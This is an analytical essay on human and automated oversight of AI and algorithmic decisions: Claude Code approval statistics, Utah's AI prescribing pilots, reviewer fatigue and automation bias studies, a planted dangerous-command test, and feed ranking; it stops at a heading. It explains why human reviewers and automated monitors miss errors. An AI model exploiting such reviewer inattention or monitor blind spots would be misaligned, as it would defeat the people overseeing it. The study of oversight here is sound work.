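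The office therefore needs both escalation and sampling, and staff have 30 days for both. Handling 1,000 escalated requests takes 20 days and checking the sample takes 9.5, so they can just manage. If the system escalated many more requests, staff would have to check a smaller sample.

### What experienced users of agents do

People who use coding agents can change how much they supervise them as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks permission before each action by default, but users can approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

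Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that these users don't intervene much more often. They interrupted only 9% of turns. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they supply context or a correction in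 about 3% of turns. Those who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Claude Code provided some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

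People were also involved less often in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent, because a programmer who notices a bad change a minute later can usually undo it. It is riskier with an agent that sends letters or prescribes drugs.

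### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is trying a planned version of the same shift. Nolla Health's AI system issues first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state, choosing from a list of skin treatments. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

| Stage | What a physician does | How long a mistake can go unnoticed |
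|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Indefinitely, if the physician misses it |
| Next stage, 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | About a day, if the physician catches it |
| Afterwards | Reviews a sample weekly | About a week, or indefinitely outside the sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* differs in some details. Two physicians approve every prescription at first, later reviews are weekly, and the final reviews are monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, physicians must agree with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the system must never miss a hard stop, a rule that blocks a prescription because, for example, the patient is pregnant or under 18.

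Nolla reports that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. If two physicians working separately chose the same treatment for 94% of patients, a system at 95% would agree with them about as often as a colleague would, but if they matched on 99%, it would agree with them less often. The state could measure how often physicians agree by having one of the two prescribe before seeing the system's choice, which would also keep that physician from deferring to the system.

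The first 100 patients alone provide limited evidence. Agreement on 95 of them is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%. The evidence on hard stops is weaker still, because few patients trigger one. If ten of the 100 did and the system caught them all, it could still miss as many as a quarter of such patients (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Hard stops are easier to test with invented patients. Correctly blocking 300 varied cases in a row would be good evidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of cases of that kind.

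Utah has already tightened this sort of rule in another pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could move to lighter review. Now it needs 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, 240 prescriptions for common blood pressure pills and ten for everything else would have been enough.

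In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Department of Commerce answered in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI must escalate cases with conflicting information, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician.

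Those safeguards work when somebody, or the system, recognises a problem. The second stage of the acne pilot can measure how often that happens, because physicians review every prescription after the system has issued it. Suppose they find six mistakes, only one of which a patient, a pharmacist or the system had already reported. In the third stage, only the sample could catch mistakes like the other five, and a 10% sample would catch on average 0.5 of them. The state would then have good reason to keep reviewing every prescription, even if agreement were 98%.

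An organization also has to be able to tighten oversight again after loosening it. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event pauses automatic prescribing and physicians must again approve every prescription, which works only if the company has enough physicians available. The housing office would not have enough staff to approve all 9,500 routine dates, which would take 47.5 staff days when it has 30. If it loosened oversight separately for damp, leaks and heating, it could later tighten oversight for just one of them. Approving a month's 1,000 damp requests would take five staff days, which the office could free by handling 250 fewer escalated requests.

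## Test whether human review catches errors

Utah's pilot and the housing office both rely on reviewers to notice bad decisions. An organisation can test whether its reviewers notice them. In one large experiment, people approved about six of every seven dangerous actions they saw. In another, people's corrections made the results slightly worse.

### Why approvals continue when review has stopped

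Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first answer people see pulls their own towards it. A housing staff member who sees "14 March" on the screen checks whether anything is wrong with that date, but might have chosen 3 March if they had started from the tenant's description. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. People saw this support either before or after making up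 their minds. Wrong support distorted their judgments, particularly when it came first.

Fatigue adds to both effects, because reviewers who face repeated requests eventually approve them by reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

A tired or trusting reviewer can still approve decisions without checking them, because approving usually takes less effort than objecting and most of the decisions are right anyway. If 4% of the housing system's dates are wrong, someone who approves every date unread will be right 96% of the time.

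Managers can also deter reviewers from objecting. Advisers in Polish job centres had the authority to overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the advisers had too much work and no clear guidelines on when to overrule the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

The agreement rate doesn't by itself show whether reviewers catch errors. An audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises the question of whether officers were using their own judgment. That is a reasonable question, but if the algorithm were right in 95% of cases, perfect reviewers would agree with it just as often.

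### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people reject dangerous permission requests. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

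The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. An automated check built by Anthropic blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may well read more carefully when a mistake could delete their own work. But that extra care would have to raise the catch rate more than sixfold to match the automated check.

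The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it could also have happened because the late group included more testers who were careless from the start. Testers who clicked through requests without reading them would have reached the fiftieth sooner.

In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but 39% of its plans. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Most individual commands are probably safe, so a 3% rejection rate might be about right, and people can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one. Still, users see a plan once, in plain language, and it concerns what they want, whereas a command may be the eightieth that day and take technical knowledge to assess. An organisation with limited staff time would probably get more from asking people a few plain-language questions about what they want than from asking them to approve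 hundreds of technical commands.

### Reviewers who do intervene

Some reviewers reject much of a machine's advice and still fail to correct its faults. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment on discriminatory recommendations in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a short arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to repay, which let the researchers pay the professionals more for choosing well.

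One group decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which considered gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

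The bias still affected the professionals' decisions. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The advice changed only a small share of choices, but it shifted them in one direction. Any single choice between two different applicants could look reasonable, so a reviewer who examined cases one at a time would have had trouble seeing the pattern.

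HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased advice more clearly. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little except the recommendation to tell them apart, which may explain the difference.

Corrections can also be bad. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mainly students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Participants could get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the prediction, and others could adjust it.

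| | Had to accept | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the final prediction (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to make adjustments made people more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, although the result was slightly less accurate. An organisation might accept this small loss of accuracy if staff would otherwise refuse to use a good system.

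More worryingly, people adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of predictions, compared with 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes when they did adjust a very inaccurate one. One likely reason is that they had the same nine facts as the model. When a pupil did far better than those facts suggested, they had no sign that the prediction was wrong. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or people with other information, might do better. Housing staff can telephone the tenant, which gives them a better chance of finding an error than rereading the form would.

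### Checking work that an agent has finished

An AI agent's finished work can contain dozens of small choices, any of which may be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the available checks despite a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

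The researchers also tracked where participants looked and what they clicked. They warn that this activity does not show someone is evaluating the work, since people can scroll, test and approve without examining the part that matters.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' company, Microsoft. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many assumed it had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. After asking the agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts.

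*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several displays for overseeing an agent that works in a web browser, in three studies of 12 people each. In the first study, participants had the agent calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

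The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised wrong answers 39% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several participants approved wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around that list, with links to the evidence for each item, and compared it with the original display. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference in a group this small. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The researchers suspect that the row of green ticks beside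 the requirements reassured people. An organisation that chose between the two by asking reviewers how sure they felt would pick the new one without learning how many errors they missed.

### When review reduces errors

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count oversight as effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. For reviewers who can overturn decisions, this leads to a simple condition. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and put right, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review removes *e* × *c* errors per decision and adds (1 − *e*) × *w*. It therefore reduces errors only if

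*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose the housing office borrows enough staff to approve all 9,500 routine dates. The system gets 4% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 15% of the errors, roughly the same share that Anthropic's testers caught, and overturn 2.5% of the correct dates.

| | Dates |
|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 380 |
| Errors caught (15% of 380) | −57 |
| Correct dates overturned (2.5% of 9,120) | +228 |
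| Wrong after review | 551 |

Review has raised the number of wrong dates by 45%. To lower that number instead, the staff would have to catch more than 228 of the 380 errors (60%), or keep catching 15% but overturn fewer than 57 correct dates, about one in 160.

The manager might not suspect anything. The staff changed 285 dates and approved the other 97%, while perfect reviewers would have approved 96%.

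If reviewers still overturn 2.5% of correct decisions, the share of errors they need to catch depends heavily on how accurate the system is.

| System's error rate | Reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| 20% | more than 10% |
| 10% | more than 22.5% |
| 4% | more than 60% |
| 1% | more than 247.5%, which is impossible |

If an office upgrades its system but keeps the same reviewers, their review can go from useful to harmful. Reviewers may also become less attentive after the upgrade. Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect.

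The table also supports sending people the cases where errors are concentrated. If the system escalates 1,000 requests and 20% of its proposed dates for them are wrong, the same mediocre reviewers would correct 30 of the 200 errors and make 20 of the 800 correct dates wrong. That would leave 10 fewer wrong dates, and the reviewers would help more if they decided those requests from scratch.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Suppose two people with these rates check every date and their mistakes are independent. If either can overturn a date, they catch more errors but spoil many more correct dates, and the total number of errors rises to about 725. If both must agree, the total falls from 380 to about 377, so the office would pay two reviewers for a net reduction of about three errors. Real reviewers would agree more often than this because they would catch the same obvious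 errors and make some of the same mistakes.

The condition counts all errors equally, but on the earlier figures a bad routine date costs €50 and a hidden emergency €5,000. The 171 additional bad dates would cost €8,550 and the 47.5 days of checking €9,500, a total of €18,050. Catching a hidden emergency saves €4,950 more than catching a bad routine date, so the review would be justified if at least four of the 57 errors caught each month were hidden emergencies, even though it increased the number of errors. The office therefore needs to record which errors its staff catch as well as how many.

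### How to run the test

The housing office can measure *c* by planting errors. It invents requests, gives them bad dates and mixes them with the real ones. Planting two errors a day among the 200 dates a reviewer checks gives 40 in a month of 20 working days. A reviewer who catches 15% of errors will find about six of the 40, and one who catches 60% will find about 24, so 40 is enough to tell them apart. Estimating a rate of 60% to within five percentage points would take about 370 planted errors.

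Airport security staff already face a test like this. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the operator whether they caught each one.

The planted errors should be rare and resemble ones the system really makes, such as assigning a routine date to a burst pipe that the tenant called a small leak. Thirteen hidden emergencies among 9,500 requests are about one in 730, so a reviewer sees one every three or four days. If the office plants one every morning, the staff will start looking for it, and the test will overstate how many real errors they catch. Someone also has to remove the invented requests before the office sends a plumber.

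Testing reviewers with planted cases works only where people know the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that for many decisions, especially about fairness, people disagree about what the unbiased outcome would have been, which makes it hard to prove that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer. The office can plant a three-week wait for a burst pipe because that is clearly an error, but it can't test whether reviewers rank damp and a lack of hot water correctly until it has decided which should come first.

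To measure *w*, the share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil, the office has to check the overrides, because planted errors do not measure it. It can show a colleague the request and the two dates, without revealing which was the system's, and ask which is better. If the colleague prefers the system's date in 80 of 100 overrides, about 228 of the month's 285 overrides made things worse. Anthropic's published results have the same gap, because they give the share of dangerous commands that people and the automated check stopped, but not the share of safe commands that they stopped.

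Time per case is easy to record, but it can show only that review isn't happening. Checking 200 dates in an eight-hour day leaves at most 2.4 minutes for each. If the typical approval takes six seconds, nobody is reading the tenants' descriptions. Two minutes may be enough time to read them, but it doesn't prove that anyone did. Comparing catch rates at the start and end of a shift would show whether fatigue is a problem and how long a shift should be.

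The office can measure anchoring by having staff record their own date before they see the system's. This would take too long for every request, but the office already decides a sample of 475 requests from scratch each month. Suppose staff choose a substantially different date for 12% of that sample but override only 3% of dates when the system's date is already on the screen. Part of the gap is harmless, since two dates can be equally good. The rest is objections staff would have raised if they had not seen the system's date first.

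Finally, reviewers need to know how well they performed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

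Most of these steps have a counterpart in the EDPS's 2025 report or in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which it published in May 2026 as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

| Step | 2025 report | 2026 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors | Gives the example of fictional threats in X-ray images | Regular simulated anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond |
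| Check overrides | Audits of how far staff depend on the system | A record and analysis of every override |
| Time cases | Enough time for each review | Average reaction time, and a maximum workload per shift |
| Record a judgment first | Suggested where time allows | Periodic tests of staff without the system |
| Give feedback | Findings from samples go into training | Lessons from failures go into training |

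The checklist also proposes sampling decision logs (for example, 10% of them), reassessing oversight whenever the system changes, and letting staff halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. A reviewer who lacks that authority may catch most planted errors but still let a real one through because they fear their manager.

Neither document sets a pass mark. The checklist suggests tracking the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, but override frequency is ambiguous by itself. In the housing example, a manager who told staff to override more often would probably get more bad dates. The checklist also suggests measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which is closer to the condition above. EU law requires human oversight of some systems, but an arrangement could appear adequate and still fail this test.

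The office should choose its own pass mark before it sees the results. If reviewers fall short, it can give them fewer cases or better information, or stop the review and use the time elsewhere. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be in use.

### When a machine does the reviewing

Another option is to have a second system review the first. It can examine every case and is as thorough on the fiftieth as on the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, and 110 got past both. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, but people would have had to read every request.

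The condition for useful review also applies to machines. Suppose the housing office's second system flags 89% of the wrong dates and 2.5% of the correct ones. It would flag 566 requests, 338 with wrong dates and 228 with correct ones, and miss 42 errors. If it replaced the flagged dates itself, fixing every wrong one but spoiling every correct one, the office would have 270 wrong dates, made up of the 42 the system missed and the 228 it spoiled.

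The office could instead have staff decide the 566 requests afresh. At their usual error rate of 3%, they would get about 17 wrong, leaving about 59 bad dates in total. Flagged requests may be harder than average, but even twice as many staff errors would leave far fewer than 380 bad dates. The work would take 11 staff days and fit within the 1,000 exceptions the office already has time for.

The amount of work left for people depends on how well a system's errors can be singled out, which accuracy does not measure. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 9,500 requests a month, that would be a difference of about 900 reviews.

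A second system can make the same mistakes as the first. If both take "small leak" literally, the 42 missed errors may include all 13 hidden emergencies, which would cost €65,000. The average catch rate of 89% would not reveal this. People therefore have to check a sample of what the second system approves, and plant hidden emergencies among the requests it reviews. They also have to check the standard it applies, because a reviewer that judges dates by average waiting time will approve a schedule in which one estate always comes last.

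Anthropic found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to systems in live use. Such changes are less frequent than ordinary permission requests, and the reviewer has a good deal to lose, so they may read each change carefully instead of approving it out of habit.

People also have to handle whatever the automated check can't resolve. When the check repeatedly blocks Claude Code and the agent can't find another way forward, the program goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The user then takes over in the conditions Bainbridge warned about. If the housing office adopts a similar arrangement, it should introduce some of its planted errors just after the second system hands the work back.

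## Keep control when systems choose whom people hear and meet

When a system orders a social feed, screens calls or shortlists job applicants, people often can't see its mistakes, whereas a reviewer in the housing office can see the date she has to check. A user may miss a friend's news because it is far down the feed, or a hospital's call because the phone never rang. The objective is also harder to control, because the company that runs a feed writes its instructions and has interests besides the user's.

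### How a feed orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how it works. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the person follows, and a simple model narrows them down. A larger model then predicts the probability that the person will like each remaining post, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and shows the post with the highest total first.

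In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply had a weight of 5. A made-up example with only these three reactions shows what such a change can do.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score if a reply counts 13.5 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| A stranger's insult to a politician | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0.61 | 0.27 |

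With the old weight on replies, the insult scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.61 and ranks above the wedding photo, but the new weight puts the photo first. The order changes when the weight passes 9, even though the user's habits and the predictions stay the same.

Li and Gao point out that the weights, unlike the predictions, are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. The weights set priorities, as the taxi planner's 20p a minute does.

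The weight mattered a lot in the example because the two posts were close, but it may matter less over a whole feed. When Li and Gao rebuilt the system and ran it on posts from the 2024 American election, the 2026 weights left the order almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.995).

### Whose objective the order serves

A feed could serve the user's impulses (what she will react to) or her considered preference (what she would choose if asked). It could also serve the company's revenue or the public interest, for instance in an election campaign where opponents can still tolerate each other. These aims overlap, since a user who hates her feed may eventually leave. But most platforms depend on advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they earn more when people stay longer and see more adverts. Engagement (likes, replies, shares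 and time spent) is easy to record and closely tracks both impulse and revenue, but it is a weaker proxy for considered preference and the public interest.

Facebook tried to improve its News Feed in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was for people to connect more with each other and consume less media alone. The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that the company was also motivated by a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and by staff fears that people would stop using Facebook.

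The new points system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment 30 points, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes scored 100 and a post with four significant comments scored 120, whether the comments were congratulatory or abusive.

As the company wanted, the fall in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many users said in repeated surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

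Publishers and politicians write what a ranking rewards, as in the Polish example. A company that tests new weights on last month's posts will therefore miss part of their effect. The housing office hardly has this problem, because favouring dripping taps doesn't make more taps drip.

Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company removed it for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced the company's "meaningful social interactions" metric. Facebook had adopted this metric to represent users' well-being, but now treated a drop in it as a reason to reject a change meant to help them.

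These documents record what staff and political parties believed, and parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own negative messaging. Nobody compared the same country with and without the change. Facebook replied that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before it existed. That is true, but it does not answer the narrower charge that the ranking rewarded anger. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

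### What users say they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts they followed. They then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed together.

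| Engagement ranking compared with latest-first | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, so it wasn't useless to them. For political tweets, it chose ones they wanted less.

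The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, putting first the ones each user had said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisan hostility, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Following people's considered preferences may therefore please them but still leave them hearing less from their opponents, which is bad for the public.

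A small change avoided much of this drawback. When a user wanted several tweets equally, Milli and colleagues ranked the ones without hostility to the other side first. Hostile content fell sharply, without an increase in the share from the user's own side. The study used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform has thousands to choose from, perhaps including civil posts by opponents that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

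A later study of 715 X users, in September and October 2024, suggests how such a gap arises. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but replied to posts that didn't. Replies were 6.8% of interactions, yet they seemed to influence the feed disproportionately. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the main source of posts that provoke anger. By his account, the company then boosted predicted replies fifteenfold for friends' posts, and anger-provoking posts fell by an order of magnitude.

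Li and Gao, by contrast, count a reply as thoughtful because it takes more effort than a click. They propose holding a post back until its predicted replies and quotes reach a threshold. In their simulation, this cut the share of exposure going to unreliable sources by 5 to 8%. When they changed the weights instead, only 1% of 2,083 combinations achieved even half that reduction. The two findings can both be right, since an unreliable article may collect reposts but few replies, while a reliable report of a speech by a hated politician may collect many angry replies. A platform that adopted the threshold to reduce falsehood would have to check separately that the threshold wasn't spreading anger.

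### Reordering feeds during a campaign

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 that tested whether the order of posts changes how people feel about political opponents. The participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic expression, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile or antidemocratic if it contained at least four of the eight.

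The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for seven. In one experiment, it pushed these posts down for a random half of the 727 participants. In the other, with 529 participants, it added more of these posts. Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Feelings towards the other party, against the control group | 95% confidence interval |
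|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer | 0.2 to 4.1 warmer |
| More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder | 0.2 to 4.8 colder |

Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry while scrolling, by about 5 points out of 100, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted, because the researchers measured them a day after it ended. It also included only partisans who used X on a computer and already saw some politics there, in the months before an election.

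Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram gave people a latest-first feed in 2020 and found no significant effect on polarization over up to three months. This is consistent with the result on X, because a latest-first feed can still be full of hostile posts.

Neither change significantly affected how often people visited X, liked posts or shared them. Companies therefore have one less excuse for leaving hostile posts at the top, though a study of this size could miss a 1% drop in activity, which a large company would notice.

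About 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience. Most people would therefore not notice if a ranking warmed or cooled their feelings towards half the country, so they wouldn't complain about it. The researchers chose which posts counted as hostile, and a government or an owner with the same access could choose differently. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. But participants whose feeds moved hostile posts down saw 91% fewer of them, which for most readers is close to removal.

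### Settings, and approval from both sides

The most direct control is a setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* notes that the 2023 formula gave a weight of −74 to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". If a few such clicks raised the predicted chance of another by one percentage point, the score of the insult in the earlier example would fall by 0.74, to below zero.

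Few people use this power. Milli and colleagues write that platforms still rank mostly by engagement because they rarely learn from surveys or buttons what users say they want. Buttons can also have little effect. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation analysed recommendations to more than 20,000 YouTube users who had volunteered their data. Pressing "dislike" prevented only about 12% of unwanted recommendations, and blocking a channel about 43%.

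Better controls can make a large difference to the feeds of people who use them, but everyone else still gets the default ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feed to favour, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement ranking.

A platform can also change the default by rewarding approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of one political camp and 10% of an equally large camp approve of one post, while 45% of each approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%, but the second ranks higher if the platform scores each post by the lower of its two approval rates, 45% against 10%. X uses a related rule for Community Notes, which are corrections that users write. A note appears only if people who have tended to disagree with each other find it helpful.

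Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) lists such rankings among possible remedies. Their weakness is that someone must decide which disagreements count. A true report that one group is mistreating another may win little approval from the first group, in which case these rankings would rank it low. They seem safer for choosing corrections, or for choosing among posts that a user wants equally, than for ordering everything.

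Another approach ranks posts without considering political sides. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that ranked people who post constantly and posts likely to be toxic lower. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Calls, applicants and dates

Users usually share the objective of a filter that blocks messages or calls, but its errors are hard to find. Suppose the housing office's email filter puts 400 messages a month in a junk folder. Staff open 50 at random and find two from tenants. That suggests the filter hides about 16 tenant messages a month, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from two to 55. Staff who looked only at the inbox would find none of them. Sending a suspicious caller to voicemail does little harm, and someone can undo the error if the call was genuine.

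Hiring systems hide errors in the same way. If a system shortlists 20 of 300 applicants, the employer learns how some of the 20 turn out but nothing about the 280 it rejected. Retraining the system on the people it selected can then reinforce its mistakes, as it could in the Dutch benefits affair. Interviewing a few rejected applicants at random would take a few extra hours and give the employer some evidence about the people the system turns away.

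A dating service has to serve two people, and its interests may conflict with theirs. If it charges a monthly subscription, it loses two customers whenever a match lasts. The number of messages sent is therefore a doubtful measure of success, and it would be better to ask both people after a first date whether they want a second. Members also have limited time to reply. If the system shows the same ten popular people to 1,000 members, each recommendation may suit the member who gets it, but most of those members will never get an answer.

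### What European law requires

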